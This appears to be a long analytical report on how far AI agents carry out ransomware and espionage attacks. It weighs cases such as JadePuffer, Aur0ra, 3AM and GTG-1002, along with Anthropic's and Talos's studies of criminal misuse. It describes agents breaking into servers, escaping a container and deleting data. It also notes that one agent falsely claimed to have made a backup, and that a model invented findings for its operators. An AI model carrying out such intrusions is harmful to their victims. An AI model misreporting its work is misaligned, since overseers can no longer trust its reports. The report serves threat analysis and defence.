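*Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that none of the government advisories cited in the MIT-linked report mention AI. The report relies on those advisories to count four groups as AI-powered, and these groups account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of the supposed AI total. FunkSec, the group with the most relevant source, accounts for under 3% of all the attacks in the sample. Even good evidence that a group used AI for something would not show that AI drove each of its attacks. The report also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as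 examples of AI-powered attacks, though both date from 2017 and spread by following fixed instructions.

The paper was dated April 2025 and circulated for months without much challenge. In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said the statistic "isn't theoretical". In late October, security researchers read the paper's method and criticized it. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and its findings "almost complete nonsense". He objected in particular to its account of REvil, an older group: "No, REvil don’t use AI to set ransom demands, CISA never said that." Marcus Hutchins said he had laughed at the title, and "when I read their methodology, I laughed even harder" (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*).

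MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. The school also gave its own article a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. According to an editor's note in that article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, the school removed references to the paper while its authors updated it. Michael Siegel, the lead author, defended the paper's main points, which he gave as the growing use of AI in ransomware attacks, the need for a way to measure it, and steps companies could take now. The need for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with a percentage given to two decimal places.

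Beaumont thought the exaggeration did practical harm because it drew attention away from stolen logins and missing login checks. He wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and others in the field agreed. But the critics could only report what they had seen so far, and the flaws in the 80% estimate did not mean the true figure was zero or would stay there. Seven months after Beaumont wrote, Sophos found STAC6994 using agents to prepare for ransomware attacks, and in November 2026 Bitdefender reported an attack on British schools that it judged to be partly agent-run.

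### When a faster attack is a different threat

Those who think agents have changed crime can accept nearly all of Sophos's findings about technique, because they argue that speed and volume matter in themselves. Ian Gray, who runs threat intelligence operations at Flashpoint, argues that once automation makes repetition easy, attackers "can afford to fail repeatedly" until something works.

Making more attempts can outweigh poor quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of a skilled person's attempts to break into a company has a 1% chance of success, and the person has time for ten. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If an agent has only a 0.5% chance per attempt but makes 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

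The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which is often wrong. If an organisation has secured 200 systems in the same way, trying all of them is closer to trying one, and 200 attempts are easier to notice than ten. Gray's argument is strongest for attacks on organisations with many different neglected systems, which the FBI found agents good at attacking, and weakest for attacks on organisations that have fixed the common weaknesses everywhere.

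Speed can matter even if the number of attempts stays the same, because many defences only work if they finish before the attack. A company that installs security fixes within three days is safe from an attacker who needs two weeks to exploit a newly announced flaw, but not from one who needs a day. Sophos reports that attackers exploited two flaws in 2026 within 24 and 36 hours of details becoming public, though it does not show that AI was responsible in either case. But in June, CISA gave AI as a reason for cutting the deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days.

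Larson's view that defence "is going to remain the same" is therefore right about what defenders should do, but they may have less time to do it. In an example from Sophos's own work, AI can help an analyst recommend within minutes that a customer isolate a machine, but the customer may then need a formal request, a scheduled maintenance period and up to 48 hours to act.

Evidence for a change in volume is thinner. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Proofpoint's detections of phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal logins or deliver malware) reached 4.5 times the previous year's level in Europe and 1.5 times worldwide. TechRadar's *European cyber threats are growing much faster than other regions* covers the same research and includes the statement that AI lets criminals work "at a scale we’ve never seen before". AI may well have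 contributed, but criminals everywhere can use it, so it does not explain why Europe's increase was so much larger. Detections can also rise because a company has more customers or better filters.

### What investigators can miss

Sophos concedes that it often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. It could study STAC6994 closely only because the attacker left the whole development system on a device that Sophos analysts could examine. Without that device, they would have seen unusually varied malware and might have assumed that a skilled human wrote it. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

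Its review of 86 tagged cases supports this more strongly than the headline result suggests. Analysts added four cases from other investigations, and these included all three in which criminals had used AI, or probably had. The tags alone led to 34 genuine cases, all involving AI as bait or as a target rather than as a tool. Routine labelling found fake AI products easily because they carry a brand name.

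The same difficulty affects Proofpoint's evidence of sloppiness. Investigators recognise AI's work by mistakes such as blank emails and comments that contradict the code, so they have less reason to suspect AI when a message is well written or a program runs properly. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) covers Proofpoint's account, from October, of AI-written phishing that gets past familiar warning signs. The company was also presenting its own way of detecting such messages, but its findings of sloppy work and of effective phishing are compatible if clumsy attackers are the easiest to identify.

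Flashpoint adds that criminals increasingly run models on their own machines and have less need to discuss them on forums. If so, public discussion could fall while use rises. This is another reason not to treat the 1,500% figure as a measure of crime. The possibility of hidden activity is also a reason to doubt low counts, but it doesn't show whether the uncounted amount is small or large.

Despite its own low count, Sophos expects criminals to catch up with what AI models can do. As evidence that criminal use lags behind the models' abilities, it cites accidents in which AI developers' test agents broke into real companies' systems. Sophos reported in July that fully autonomous campaigns remained unconfirmed at scale. In November, Google found a server running one such system, but a single server does not establish that these campaigns are happening at scale.

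## How much of a break-in agents carry out without a person

Google's single server doesn't settle how much of an ordinary criminal break-in agents can carry out on their own. This matters most to people who think one criminal can now do the work of a team, because an agent that needs help every few minutes saves its operator little time. The sceptics could accept that agents do a good deal on their own and still call the crime familiar, though they also doubt that people have become much less involved.

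People can take part in an attack in at least three ways: choosing the victim and the goal, deciding when to move from one stage to the next, and carrying out the steps. An agent may carry out every step while a person still makes both kinds of decision, and an investigator examining the victim's machines will mostly see the steps rather than the decisions. Three criminal operations from 2026 and one espionage campaign from 2025 are documented in enough detail to examine these roles separately.

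### JadePuffer, from first entry to ransom demand

The boldest claim of autonomy comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) described what he judged to be the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion attack that a language model ran from start to finish. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

The attack went through two machines. The first was a server for building AI applications, which was open to the internet and had a known weakness that no one had fixed. Once inside, the agent searched the server for passwords, cloud logins, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to paid AI services. It copied the server's database, read the copies and deleted them. It looked for other systems on the internal network, found a file store that still had its factory password, and opened the files whose names suggested they held logins. It also set the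 server to contact the attacker's machine every half hour.

The real target was the second machine, a production server with a database and a service that stored settings for the victim's applications. The agent signed in to the database with an administrator's login and created an administrator account for itself on the settings service. It spent about eight minutes checking whether it could get from the database into the rest of the machine. Then it encrypted all 1,342 stored settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom demand in the database, and then deleted whole databases. Sysdig recorded more than 600 separate actions.

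Clark's best evidence that nobody was typing is the speed with which the agent recovered from a failed login. The agent had created its administrator account, but its first attempt to log in failed. Twelve seconds after the failure, it tested two possible explanations at once. At 31 seconds, it deleted the faulty account and built a new one by a different route, in 15 lines of code, and 11 seconds later it was in. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, work out the cause and write the replacement. A fixed script could have been just as fast, but only if its programmer had foreseen that particular fault. The agent made several corrections of this kind. For example, when it could not delete one database because of a link to another, its next command took account of the link.

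The agent was far less competent at extortion. According to Clark, the encryption key appeared once in the program's output, and the agent never stored it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. There is a small chance that a copy survived in records Sysdig could not see, because the agent evidently received the output of its commands and used it to correct its errors.

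The Bitcoin address in the demand has long appeared as an example in developers' documentation, so a language model might have reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and its owner moves every deposit on immediately. The operator may have controlled that wallet and given the agent its address. Clark could not tell which explanation was right because Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions. In either case, the wallet's history does not show that a JadePuffer victim paid.

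Before deleting the databases, the agent wrote that it had backed up their contents to another server. Sysdig found no evidence that it had. If the note was wrong, the attacker had destroyed data that might have been worth a second ransom. ZeroFox, another security company, concluded after Sysdig's disclosure that the programs autonomous agents write are still unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. JadePuffer's first demand is an example, although one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

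### What the person behind JadePuffer did

Some of the coverage described the attack as more autonomous than Sysdig had. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes descriptions of an attack "without any human oversight". Clark corrected this within days, telling CyberScoop that "a human still set up and pointed the operation". That person also supplied the servers behind it and chose the victim.

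The person may also have supplied the administrator's login that the agent used to enter the target's database. Sysdig never saw the agent collect this login, and Clark's written report calls its origin unknown. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (2026), relays a fuller explanation from an interview with Clark, that someone had obtained the login in an earlier compromise and passed it to the operation. The agent broke into the first server by itself, but it appears to have started its attack on the real target with the kind of access that an affiliate would otherwise buy from a broker.

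"End-to-end" therefore somewhat overstates what the agent did. It did not choose the victim and probably did not obtain the access itself. It did the technical work between receiving a login and leaving a ransom demand, which is a large part of an affiliate's job, and Sysdig saw no sign that anyone helped it with that work.

Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complained that second-hand accounts overlooked the operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, he points out that people were using JadePuffer, Sysdig's name for the operator, to refer to the agent. An entry in WatchGuard's *Ransomware* listings does roughly this, describing JadePuffer as an agentic attacker that spread ransomware across a network "without human intervention".

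Sysdig has not identified the model that ran the attack. CyberScoop reported evidence that the attack had used several models, because the agent had obtained keys for services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Сизов reports that Clark later explained the keys were part of what the agent had stolen. They do not show which model ran the attack.

### Whether the first machine was a decoy

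Security companies often put deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet to watch what attackers do with them. Clark's wording strongly suggests that the first server was one of these decoys, though he does not say so outright. He writes that the agent read and acted on "planted" text, and that a file it saved stayed inside a "jail", an enclosure that keeps a program away from the real system. The server was also still open to the same attack after Sysdig published its findings, which would be strange for a customer's machine.

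If the server was a decoy, Sysdig had set up the environment where the agent did its early work, probably including some of the logins it found. The case would still be a fair test of whether an agent can connect many steps and recover from errors, but a poor guide to how it would do against a company whose staff were trying to stop it.

If the first server was a decoy, that would also explain why the record is so complete. The agent worked on the second server through the first, so Sysdig could capture its commands as they passed. Clark does not mention examining the second server or speaking to its owner, whom Sysdig has not named. The figure of 1,342 settings also appears in the agent's demand, which the agent revised to include it two minutes after writing the first version. The figure may be right, but outsiders have no second source for it.

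WatchGuard notes that most of what is known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig's research. No other company seems to have independently confirmed the attack, in July or since. Sysdig published more technical evidence than companies usually do, so others can check its reasoning, but not what happened to the victim.

### JadePuffer's return

In a second report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, Sysdig identified the same operator by the contact address in the new ransom note. The attacker had returned to the same first machine with purpose-built ransomware in place of the agent's improvised scripts. The new program could encrypt about 180 types of file, including trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates would cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. It also protected the encryption key so that the attacker could recover it later, and the operator could now sell a working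 decryption service.

Someone had therefore corrected the worst flaw in the first attack. Clark thinks the operator had been investing in reusable tools, but his evidence does not show whether a person wrote the new program, bought it or had a model write it. The fix was made between the attacks rather than during one, so it looks more like the work of an operator who had learned from a mistake than of an agent left running.

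During the attack, the agent faced a harder problem than a failed login. It could not download the ransomware, and the application it had entered ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. The agent wrote a series of scripts to escape the container, each fixing a specific failure in the previous one, and had a complete version in under five and a half minutes. This is better evidence of sustained independent work than the 31-second correction, because the agent pursued one goal through several different failures.

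It is less clear whether the attack did any damage. Clark does not explain how the ransomware reached the machine after the download failed, or give a count of encrypted files. If the machine was a decoy, the attack on it had no real victim. Clark thinks the operator was tracking several targets, based on a label in the agent's commands, but he identifies no others. He found no evidence of data theft in either attack.

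### Aur0ra, where people kept the first and last steps

Sysdig inferred from the attacker's behaviour that it was an agent. Sophos had more direct evidence in the case of Aur0ra, a ransomware operation that steals data as well as encrypting it. In late August 2026 Sophos recovered files left by Cursor, a commercial AI coding assistant the attackers were using, and some of the instructions they had given it.

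Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the attackers gave the agents stolen logins, a target and an objective. The agents then mapped the victim's network, searched shared folders, documents and backups for more passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further input. They gained administrator control over all the accounts and computers of some victims, three of whom later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

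People still broke in at the start and released the ransomware at the end, while agents took over much of the slow, skilled work in between. Criminals have less to gain from automating the break-in because they can buy initial access fairly cheaply. They have reason to release the ransomware themselves because this step is hard to undo and a careless agent can lose them the ransom, as the first JadePuffer attack showed.

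However, the operators also set the agents narrower tasks, such as finding a victim's backups, and once told an agent to abandon an approach that risked attracting attention. The amount of supervision an agent needs greatly affects how many victims one person can handle. An operator who only checks in now and then can supervise several break-ins at once, but one who has to read everything an agent does can't. "Little input" could describe a wide range of supervision between these two.

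Counts of victims give only a rough idea of how often the agents failed. Sophos found that they gained administrator control in some networks, which implies that they did not in others. According to Vali Cyber, a security company, one Russian-speaking affiliate of Aur0ra compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries, and only four of them later appeared on the leak site. The other attacks did not necessarily fail, since leak sites omit victims who paid and the affiliate may have lacked the time or interest to finish some attacks. The count also doesn't show whether an agent got stuck or a person decided the victim was not worth extorting.

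The security companies CloudSEK and Gambit Security also analysed Aur0ra's operations. Gambit described the attacks as semi-automated, which agrees with Sophos's division of the work. Markovic notes that both companies apparently relied on the same files, which the attackers had left open to the internet. Their agreement with each other is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

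The files show that the agents ran on models made by Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and Cursor. The attackers used Anthropic's models almost entirely at first and added the others around the time they moved from building tools to breaking into networks. Sophos is highly confident that the group had also used AI to test whether its tools could get past security software, much as STAC6994 did. Aur0ra's agents therefore both prepared tools beforehand and worked inside victims' networks, but only the work inside networks counts as an AI-operated attack.

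### 3AM and the gaps between commands

In September 2026 an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a British school estate, a group of schools with connected computer systems. The affiliate stole financial data, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026). Bitdefender investigated the attack, the first it had handled that looked partly human and partly agent-run. It had neither the agent's files nor a recording from a decoy system, so it relied largely on the timing of the attacker's commands.

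On 13 September the attacker ran a command that failed. The attacker ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and replaced it with a completely different approach 47 seconds later. Baciu argues that a person would probably have taken longer to rewrite the command completely than to make the small change. Across nine retries, the gaps ranged from 40 to 101 seconds and were unrelated to how much of the command had changed.

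Before this sequence, the commands were simpler and came two to 16 minutes apart, as if someone were reading the results and deciding what to do next. The attacker also took minutes to move from one task to another. Baciu attributes this pattern to a person choosing the tasks while a model dealt with the commands that failed.

The attacker's commands contained other signs that a model had written them. One contacted the school's backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake typical of writing from memory. The attacker also numbered successive versions of the same script, labelled their output and created files to confirm that steps had worked. The choice of tools did not help show whether a model was involved, because the attacker mostly used programs that come with Windows. Such programs were involved in 84% of the high-severity attacks in Bitdefender's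 earlier analysis of about 700,000 security incidents.

The attacker also linked the schools' separate account systems so that an account at one school could access machines at another. This work is fiddly because one wrong detail makes it fail, and the attacker completed it by running checks and correcting errors. Baciu thinks the work suits an AI model, but he calls this "interpretation and not a finding", and it would equally suit a patient network administrator.

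The timings suggest an agent, but they come from only nine retries, and a person could have produced them. An affiliate with a prepared list of alternatives could switch to a completely different command as quickly as to a slightly different one. Bitdefender also could not rule out that a person was copying error messages into a chatbot and pasting back its answers. A gap of 40 seconds or more leaves enough time for that, but JadePuffer's gaps of 12 and 19 seconds hardly do.

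If a person was copying and pasting, the model still chose many of the commands, but it was not acting as an agent because it had no tools of its own. The school would have suffered the same harm, but the operator would have been much more limited, because a person who has to relay every message can attend to only one network at a time.

### GTG-1002, an espionage campaign with a number attached

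The most widely repeated estimate of how much agents do on their own comes from a case of spying rather than crime. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. They included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. It estimated that the model had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign.

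The group had connected the model to ordinary security-testing tools. The model scouted the targets, looked for weaknesses, tested ways in, collected logins and sorted stolen data by its value. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and the choice of which data to take. This division of work resembles Aur0ra's, except that GTG-1002's model also took part in the initial break-ins.

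Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90% on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to the model. The figure doesn't show that only a tenth or a fifth of a human team was still necessary. The agent's share of JadePuffer's recorded actions would be close to 100%, even though a person chose the victim, set up the servers and perhaps provided the login. In both cases, the agent's share of decisions about where to attack and what to do with the results would be much lower. The four to six approvals are more informative than the percentage because they show what the people kept for themselves.

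The model's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting logins that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since people had to check the model's findings. JadePuffer's unconfirmed backup and the overconfident notes of STAC6994's agents suggest that the problem remained in mid-2026, although models had improved a good deal by then.

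Outside researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, who had criticised the MIT-linked paper a few weeks earlier, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could look for. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked in *Ars Technica* why models would work so obediently and capably for attackers when they regularly refuse or mislead everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct the speed given in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

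Beaumont's objection has held up better than Tentler's question. Without technical traces, the victims' side of the story cannot be checked, and Anthropic's percentage depends on its own reading of its own records. The later cases partly answer Tentler's question, because Aur0ra's files show that other attackers got useful work from commercial models in 2026. But they do not establish that GTG-1002 reached 80 or 90% a year earlier.

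### How investigators infer AI from traces

The disagreement over these cases is partly about what a trace can prove. Investigators may be able to tell whether a model wrote the code without knowing whether a model chose the next step or whether a person was supervising.

Commented code is a common clue that an AI was involved. JadePuffer's agent explained the purpose of its commands in ordinary language, even in short programs that it used only once. People rarely bother to do this, but language models do it by default, so the comments are strong evidence that a model wrote the code. However, a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and run it by hand. A lack of comments is only weak evidence that a person wrote the code, since an operator can tell a model to leave them out.

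Characteristic mistakes, too, are evidence only about who wrote the text. The example Bitcoin address and 3AM's mistaken request to the backup software both look like a model filling a gap from its training data. But people also copy examples from documentation and misremember instructions, so these mistakes are somewhat weaker evidence than the comments.

The speed of a correction is better evidence of who chose the next step, especially when the correction fits the fault. Simple automation can be fast, and a person can diagnose an unfamiliar error, but an accurate diagnosis and a new program within 31 seconds are hard to explain unless a model was involved. Slower corrections are harder to interpret, so the 3AM case is weaker evidence than JadePuffer.

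Sysdig had another clue that Bitdefender lacked. The agent found ordinary written text on the machine and responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text, which an ordinary scanner could not have done. Sysdig saw this behaviour in sessions weeks apart, so coincidence is unlikely. Clark does not disclose what the text was or how the agent responded, perhaps so that Sysdig can use the same trick again, so outsiders have to trust his description. A person could also have understood the text, so this clue is most useful when combined with speed.

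Clark calls his four lines of evidence independent, but the comments and the Bitcoin address mainly support the same conclusion, that a model wrote the code. To see why this matters, suppose an investigator starts with a one in ten chance that an agent ran an attack, or odds of 1 to 9. A clue that is 12 times as common in agent-run attacks as in others would raise the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the odds to 144 to 9, or about 94%, while one that only repeats the first would leave the probability near 57%. Clark's conclusion is still convincing, but mostly because of the speed and accuracy of the corrections.

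Records from the attacker's side are better evidence than any of these clues. Aur0ra's files show what the operators asked for and what the agents did, so Sophos did not have to guess whether a model was involved. Anthropic could read GTG-1002's requests directly. But investigators get such records only when an attacker is careless or a developer notices the misuse.

Traces on a victim's machine cannot rule out human supervision. An operator who watches an agent and lets it continue leaves no trace there, and a brief approval may look like an ordinary pause. Sysdig can therefore say only that it saw no human help during JadePuffer's technical work, not that nobody supervised it. JadePuffer and Aur0ra are still good evidence that agents can carry out long sequences of work inside poorly protected networks. None of the four cases shows an agent both choosing a victim on its own and carrying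 the crime through to a payment.

The table compares the four cases with GTG-2002, the earlier extortion operation against at least 17 organisations. A dash means that the evidence described here does not show whether people or AI carried out that stage.

| Case | Choosing victims | Getting in | Moving through the network | Stealing or encrypting data | Making the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
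| JadePuffer, first attack | Person | Agent entered the first machine; the login for the real target came from elsewhere | Agent | Agent encrypted and deleted data; theft unconfirmed | Agent left a demand; no known negotiation |
| Aur0ra | People | People | Agents, with occasional direction from people | People released the ransomware; theft — | — |
| 3AM | — | — | Probably mixed: a person chose tasks and a model retried failed commands | — | — |
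| GTG-1002 (espionage) | People | Model, after a person approved the attack | Model, after a person approved the use of stolen logins | Model collected and sorted data; people decided what to take | None |
| GTG-2002 | Criminal, from the agent's scan results | Agent scanned and assisted; exact division unclear | Agent assisted; exact division unclear | Agent copied and organised data; no encryption | Agent helped to set and word the demands |

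## Whether agents make unskilled criminals dangerous

Aur0ra's operators could already break into a network and release ransomware themselves, so agents mainly saved them work. It would be more worrying if agents let people with neither skill carry out such attacks, because there are many more people without these skills than with them.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that criminals with few technical skills had used AI for work that once took years of training, and the FBI's November alert made a similar claim. The opposing view is that AI amplifies existing skill, so experts gain a great deal while beginners end up with programs they can't fix. McArdle, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, takes a position between the two in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*. He thinks AI moves every attacker up a level, so that a complete novice can produce "reasonably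 okay malware" and a skilled attacker can master advanced methods sooner.

How much AI helps beginners is a separate question from how dangerous it makes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a beginner's chance of completing an attack from 1% to 5%, and an expert's from 60% to 70%. The beginner's chance has grown fivefold, but the expert is still 14 times as likely to succeed. If there are 20 beginners for every expert and each makes one attempt, the beginners' share of successful attacks rises from a quarter to nearly 60%. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) makes a similar argument from numbers, calling AI systems in effect "a universal adviser to help people do harmful things".

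### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the largest body of evidence, Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Automated safeguards and staff investigations had identified the accounts, and the researchers included only those they knew enough about to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They summarised what each user had done and found 13,873 uses of techniques in the summaries.

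| What users got the model to help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most users therefore wanted help preparing an attack, and few wanted help moving through a network. The figure for lateral movement may be low because some users did that part by hand or with another company's model, or because Anthropic closed some accounts before their users got that far. The study also ended in March 2026, before the JadePuffer and Aur0ra investigations.

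Four in five of the users had misused the agent Claude Code. But risk scores were about the same for users who had only used the ordinary chatbot and users who had only used agents.

Each account's risk score ran from 0 to 100 and was the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. The researchers added the parts because multiplying them would give a total of zero to anyone with a zero in one part, such as someone who built working malware but had no known victim. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A beginner can score fairly high without having harmed anyone.

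The share of accounts scored as medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in what criminals do, though they say better detection may have contributed. They saw more people with low or middling skill using the model in live break-ins, and more requests related to exploring accounts and copying out data.

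Better detection could produce the whole rise even if criminals had not changed. There were about 0.50 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second, so the rise would follow if Anthropic had become two and a half times better at finding riskier users, relative to the rest. The way the researchers chose accounts could have the same effect. An investigator who examines an account more closely learns more about the damage, which makes the account more likely to enter the sample and to score high. If Anthropic also began to block simple misuse earlier, it would have learned less about those users, and fewer of them would have qualified for the sample.

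The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Use of the model to develop attack tools fell by 12%, while its use for exploring accounts rose by 8.9%. Small changes like these can move many accounts into a higher category if their scores were just below the threshold. Use may well have drifted towards higher risk, but the jump from 33.5% to 56.1% is a poor measure of how far.

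### What a correlation of 0.28 means

The researchers also compared each user's apparent technical skill with the rest of the risk score, excluding skill from the total so that it wasn't compared partly with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means that two things do not rise and fall together and 1 means that they do so perfectly. Differences in skill therefore account statistically for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

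Among these users, how skilled someone seemed only weakly predicted how concerning the rest of their activity was, though skilled users tended to score somewhat higher.

The correlation can't establish that AI has made skill unimportant. Nobody measured what the same people could do without AI, and the score does not reflect whether their attacks worked. Anthropic also had to judge people's skill from sessions in which a model supplied much of the expertise, and errors in those judgements would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a great deal.

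Selection could also weaken the apparent link between skill and danger. Suppose that 60 of 100 skilled users do something dangerous, as do 100 of 1,000 beginners. Skill matters a lot in this group, since the rates are 60% and 10%. Now suppose that the company excludes 800 of the harmless beginners because it banned them after a few clumsy requests and knows too little about them. The sample then contains all 100 skilled users but only 200 beginners, 100 of them dangerous. The rates are now 60% and 50%, and skill appears to make hardly any difference.

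Guru and colleagues consider orchestration a stronger sign of danger than skill. They use the term for linking a model to tools so that it can carry out many stages of an attack in a row. Their example is the espionage group GTG-1002, which scored the maximum of 100 although dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques. But building such a system takes skill, and Anthropic attributed this one to a state. A beginner would need someone else to build one, which is now less of an obstacle because beginners can get copies of the free agent system in the FBI's November alert.

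### What criminals' own logs show

Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, had better evidence of what people got from AI when they asked it for help. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses chat logs, instruction files and other traces that AI tools left on criminals' machines. The criminals had exposed this material online by mistake, according to *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026).

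Biasini found that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI, which seems to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. Beginners made malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and could not improve them much. Experts built far more capable systems. One, a toolkit of more than a dozen specialised agents, broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, without anyone operating it.

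Most of the people he describes fall between these extremes. One French speaker used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing logins. The system worked from a list of 9,180 machines and appears to have collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. AI made up for this person's weak programming, but they already understood the crime. Axios calls them a novice-to-intermediate software developer, but Talos also rated them as intermediate at running attacks, and the recovered files included ways of making money from stolen logins.

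A Portuguese speaker, whom Talos rated as a junior-to-intermediate security tester, repeatedly had to ask how to run the code the model wrote. The model carried out more than 500 commands over 64 sessions. It once tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Some of this person's work may have been legitimate testing for clients. Another user, apparently a novice, kept asking the model to find serious flaws of every kind but could not tell it where to look.

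One case in the logs better fits the idea of a beginner's advantage. A Chinese speaker mostly supplied goals, logins and occasional hints, while an AI assistant took more than 4,200 actions in two long sessions. The assistant found a way to watch recordings from surveillance cameras without an account. Its later attempt to take over a server failed.

Biasini does not state how many criminals the logs came from or how many were beginners. The sample consists of people careless enough to expose their files, so it may make criminals in general look clumsier than they are. Talos also judged skill from the same material that showed how each project turned out, so its analysts may have rated people as less skilled because their projects failed. Some criminals who used AI may also have been able to commit the same crimes without it. One person in the sample secretly mined cryptocurrency on as many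 as 582 machines, gaining access mainly by trying weak or factory-set passwords, and nothing in the recovered conversations links AI to the mining tools.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic measured how concerning people's use of a model was, while Talos looked at what users managed to build and do. Beginners may now attempt many of the same things as experts but still fail more often.

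### Ransomware that its maker could not check

Anthropic's 2025 report describes the best-known case of a beginner selling ransomware. The company found that a UK-based seller, whom it tracks as GTG-5004, had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for disguising programs cost $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently could not write the encryption or fix complicated faults without Claude, but judged the ransomware capable.

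Anthropic reported no victims and gave no sales figures. The seller could also have used leaked ransomware code, which criminals can find for free, so AI helped less than it would have if the only alternative were writing the program unaided. However, security software is less likely to recognise new code than a well-known leak. Buyers would still have had to break into a network before they could use the kit.

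CrowdStrike, another security company, dealt with a less successful maker of AI-written ransomware. Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president at the company, told the Australian news agency AAP that this person "didn’t understand proper cryptography". Dudley-Nicholson's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online* reports that CrowdStrike's researchers used the resulting flaws to undo the ransomware, and the criminal did not get paid. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes two ransomware families with the same encryption flaws, which the company traced to templates from an AI model without safeguards.

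GTG-5004 and the criminal in Meyers's account may have been equally unable to tell whether their programs were any good. Anyone can check that ransomware makes files unreadable, but it takes knowledge of cryptography to check that nobody else can restore them, and a model may not detect its own mistakes. Anthropic describes no attempt to break GTG-5004's encryption, so that product could have had hidden flaws too. JadePuffer's agent made the opposite mistake when it failed to keep the key. Either mistake can cost a criminal the ransom, but only weak encryption helps the victim, and only after an expert finds the weakness.

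This supports CrowdStrike's view that criminals typically need technical expertise to use AI successfully, because they have to spot its errors. But in the foreword to the full report, CrowdStrike's chief executive wrote that AI had "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones". Both statements can be true if beginners have improved from a very low level. CrowdStrike also reported a much-quoted 89% rise in attacks by criminals and spies who use AI. That figure does not show how much AI helps beginners, because it covers attackers of every skill level and includes attacks in which AI may have made no difference.

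Relying on AI also does not always mean that a criminal lacks skill. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. An investigator who saw only how much code the model wrote could have mistaken this person for a beginner.

The report's strongest evidence that AI can replace missing skill comes from employment fraud rather than hacking. North Korean workers who apparently could not write basic code or professional English without AI were getting and keeping remote programming jobs at Western companies to raise money for the state. Unlike a lone ransomware maker, however, they had colleagues who reviewed their code and could point out mistakes.

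### Trials with beginners

None of these cases shows what the same people would have managed without AI. Controlled trials can test this by giving similar people the same tasks with and without AI.

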